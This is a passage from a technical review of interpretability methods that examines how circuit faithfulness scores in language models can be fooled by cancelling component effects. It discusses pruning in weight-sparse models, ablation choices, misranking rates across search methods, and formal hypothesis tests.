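On the search prompts, the circuit with only P and the circuit with only Q both score 100 percent, so neither faithfulness nor size gives a reason to prefer P. Yet Q has no net influence in the full model, and the circuit with only Q gives the wrong pronoun whenever the genders match. It looks faithful because removing P lowers the logit difference by 3 and removing R raises it by 3, so the two changes cancel.

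Larger models have many more combinations that cancel. Suppose 10 components each add 0.1 to the score and 10 others each subtract 0.1. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of components to remove, 184,756 (about 18 percent) contain equal numbers of each kind, so removing any one of these sets would leave the score unchanged.

Passing more of the 2022 tests does not show which circuit is right. Niels and Iván, in a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, described a toy model in which node A does the task alone while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. Node A alone passes the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and so do all three nodes together. The minimality test counts each constant node as necessary because removing only one spoils the output, but removing both changes nothing because their outputs cancel. They argue that the minimality test should cover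 groups of nodes as well as single nodes.

### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models

A 2026 forum discussion raised this concern about weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* had reported that pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models with a similar loss. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely reproduced that result, then examined whether the small circuits worked like the models they came from.

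One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", instead of "he" and "she". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 percent accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder to fit, but the result shows that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model does not do.

Drori also found components whose roles changed after pruning. One attention head attended to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. Another node detected questions only after pruning.

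The clearest evidence comes from a task much like the invented example, with two names of opposite genders in every pruning prompt. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the runs reached a low enough loss. On new prompts with two names of the same gender, the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits relied on a rule that worked on the pruning prompts but differed from the one the model uses.

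These results show that pruning can find the wrong circuit, but they do not isolate cancellation as the cause. Drori describes another way a small circuit can get a misleadingly good score. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer norm magnifies the little that the circuit writes. Holding the layer norm's scale at its original values led to much larger circuits, and it improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another. The original work used mean ablation. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suggests in hindsight that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is useful.

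A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), ablates one weight at a time across many texts, so it cannot select removals that offset each other. It scores an explanation by how much of the ablation's effect the explanation accounts for. This method doesn't explain how the weights work together.

### Ablating random parts of the complement

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into separate mechanisms, raised the issue of cancellation in a comment. The commenter had seen similar problems when pruning graphs of these mechanisms, and argued that ablating everything outside the circuit at once lets a search leave out important nodes if the effects of removing them cancel. The commenter proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead, or subsets chosen adversarially to do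 the most damage. A good circuit should keep the output close to the full model's whichever subset is ablated.

The contributions listed in earlier sections show why this could work. Heads A, B and C contribute +2.0, +1.5 and +1.0, opposing heads D and E contribute −0.9 and −0.6, and everything else contributes +0.5. The table gives the gap between each circuit's score and the model's score of 3.5, assuming contributions are additive and every subset of the complement is equally likely.

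| Circuit | Gap with the whole complement ablated | Average gap over all subsets | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A and B both look perfect under complete ablation, but the circuit that includes the opposing heads scores better on random subsets. The researcher has to measure the gap for each subset before averaging, because the average score for A and B is exactly 3.5 and averaging the scores first would make the gaps cancel again.

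An adversary also needs limits, because otherwise it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular prompts. The commenter's group therefore has it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The comment includes no measurements for Drori's circuits, so the support for the proposal is the argument itself and experience with a different method.

### Fourteen tasks and four search methods

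*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often choosing by faithfulness gives the wrong circuit. It compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher by keeping more of the model. Ten of its tasks used small semi-synthetic models from InterpBench, a benchmark that supplies the known mechanism. The other four, which involved names, years, docstrings and acronyms, used pretrained models and circuits that researchers had identified by hand.

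They defined the better circuit by its behaviour on 100 new prompts. With the complement resample-ablated, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included:

$$Q(C) = \text{share of new prompts on which } C \text{ and } M \text{ give the same answer}$$

The year task was an exception, where any later year counted as correct. For each prompt they averaged over three other prompts that supplied the replacement values. The main faithfulness score *F* was the negative KL divergence from the model's predictions on a separate set of 100 prompts. A pair is misranked when

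$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

so that *F* favours *W*, the circuit that agrees with the model less often.

Geng and colleagues found the circuits with four methods: edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG, ACDC, and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. They ran each method with 30 random seeds per task and 100 search prompts per seed, for 1,680 circuits in all. The table shows the percentage of same-method circuit pairs that KL divergence misranked. The columns differ only in the ablation used to compute *F*.

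| Circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Pretrained models, EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Pretrained models, ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Pretrained models, Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |
| Pretrained models, all methods | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Semi-synthetic models, all methods | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |

These errors also occur in circuits that no search method produced. Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing part of a known circuit, from one component up to 75 percent of it, with components from outside it. Under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of these circuit pairs on the four pretrained tasks.

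The logit difference gave the most extreme result. On the name task, it misranked 2.9 percent of the swapped circuits' pairs under resample ablation but 79 percent (12,671 of 16,110) under zero ablation, where choosing the circuit with the lower score would have worked better. The study treats a higher logit difference as better and doesn't compare it with the full model's, so leaving out opposing edges can raise a circuit's score. That may contribute to the 79 percent, but the low rate under resample ablation shows that the replacement values matter too.

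### How much the misrankings matter

Many of the mistakes are small. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values, one changed answer usually moves *Q* by a third of a point. Under resample ablation, the 959 misranked pairs from the search methods on pretrained models had a median loss of 0.67 points, or two answers in 300, and only 36 lost five points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these counts, so chance may have decided which circuit counted as better in many pairs. The mistakes were larger under zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

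Faithfulness scores are also noisy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how far two scores for the same circuit can differ when only the sample of test prompts changes. With 200 prompts, the median estimate was 5.6 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is a weak reason to prefer one circuit over another.

The comparison between ablations also favours resampling by design, because *Q* itself uses resample ablation. The higher error rates for faithfulness scores based on mean or zero ablation show that these scores predict behaviour under resampling less well, but can't show which ablation best reveals the mechanism.

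The definition of "better" causes a further problem for opposing components. GPT-2 small already gets nearly every name prompt right, so leaving out the negative name mover heads hardly changes its answers or lowers *Q*. A circuit that includes these heads could match the model's probabilities more closely than one without them, but differ from the model's answer on one more prompt. The study would then count it as an error that KL divergence ranks the circuit with these heads higher.

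*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also scores circuits against the model's own choices instead of the correct answers. This penalises a circuit that is right where the model is wrong, which can happen when the circuit lacks opposing components. The penalty matters only if the model makes enough mistakes, and it makes very few on the name task.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which a circuit's components receive unfamiliar inputs from the ablated rest of the model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs that differed in *Q* by at least 0.5 points and were still misranked on new prompts. They restored the intact model's values on some connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of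 the groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replacement values affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that particular connections caused the mistake, because the study had no random controls. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily 50 attempts can reverse any close ranking.

### Random circuits of the same size

One check against false confidence compares a circuit with random circuits of equal size. *CircuitKIT* reports the difference in standard deviations:

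$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Comparing a circuit with random circuits would not reveal whether it scores well because it leaves out components that work against the task. Suppose random circuits average 5 percent of the model's score, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A circuit at 86 percent then has a *z*-score of about 16, and one at 129 percent has a *z*-score of about 25, so exceeding the model's own score makes the result look more impressive.

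Beating random circuits is also easy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat all 100 of their random counterparts, so the comparison cannot rank them. A search keeps the best of many candidates, while each random circuit is a single draw. Running the search on a task that the model does not perform, as Drori did, is a fairer control because it gives the search the same freedom to find combinations of components whose effects cancel.

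*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made the comparison harder by using larger random circuits. The name circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. The paper measured faithfulness as the squared gap between circuit and model, which penalises overshoot. But a circuit at 129 percent of the model's score is still much closer to that score than a random circuit near zero, so it could pass this harder comparison too.

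### Ablating the circuit instead of its complement

Another check is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports that performance then drops sharply. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter in the full model, but not that they play the same roles there as in the pruned circuit.

When contributions simply add up and the empty circuit scores zero, the complement's score follows directly from the circuit's:

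$$F(M \setminus C) = F(M) - F(C)$$

The check then adds no information. The complement of the circuit containing A and B scores 0, so the circuit looks perfectly necessary even though it omits C, D and E. The complement of the circuit containing A, B and C scores −1.0, which would show that the circuit omits components that work against the task, but only if the researcher reports the score. If the measure is accuracy, a complement that gives the wrong answer a higher logit counts as strong evidence that the circuit is necessary.

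Copy suppression can hide the omission, because D and E may stop working against the task once A, B and C are removed. The complement may then score +0.5 instead of −1.0.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues found that, on the name and year tasks, ablating the circuit's edges with values from corrupted prompts moved the model further from its normal score than ablating every edge did. They suggest that every edge in the circuit may be essential, and conclude that ablating the circuit is not a sufficient check by itself. Opposing edges outside the circuit could also produce this pattern, because they would remain active and push the score below the score with every edge ablated. This explanation would fit Miller and colleagues' finding that the name circuit overshoots in edge-level tests, but Shi and colleagues did not test it.

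### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. The equivalence test checks whether circuit and model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt:

$$\left|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the score of the rest of the model still varies with the full model's score. The minimality test checks whether any edges in the circuit matter no more than edges added at random.

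| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models with known circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Equivalence is the most useful of these tests for detecting that a circuit leaves out opposing heads. Such a circuit should outscore the model on most prompts, and would therefore fail. But a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt would also fail, while one that scores 2 above the model on half of the prompts and 2 below it on the other half would pass. The researcher therefore still needs the direction and size of the gaps.

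The independence test could detect omitted components whose opposition to the task varies with the prompt, provided they stay active without the circuit, which copy-suppressing heads may not do. The minimality test, like the 2022 version, cannot find missing edges. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real violations.

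Their follow-up to the minimality test did show some signs of components working against the task. They could remove about 20 percent of the name circuit's edges with little effect, but the gap between the circuit and the full model did not grow steadily as they removed more. They cite the negative name mover heads as an example of the complexity behind this pattern.

### The case for faithfulness

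Researchers test faithfulness causally, by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect on its output. Counting how many components a circuit shares with a published one is a poor substitute, because one missing connection can break a nearly complete circuit. *PAHQ* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Hanna and colleagues that circuits sharing 90 percent of their nodes with the human-made circuit could have a faithfulness of only 51 percent, or 0.

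The misranking study found a higher error rate in pretrained models than in models with known circuits. This gives little support to the argument that mistakes on models with known circuits may not matter in practice because those models are unlike trained ones. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed, so the gap may not come from how the models were made. But nobody knows the full mechanism in the pretrained models, so the only standard there is agreement with the model's answers.

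The same study shows that faithfulness scores can rule out bad circuits. On the name task, Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit with 90 versions in which they had replaced between 20 and 75 percent of the edges. KL divergence misranked none of these comparisons under resample ablation and 10 under mean ablation. With mean ablation, it did much worse when only 5 percent of the edges differed, misranking 25 of 30 comparisons.
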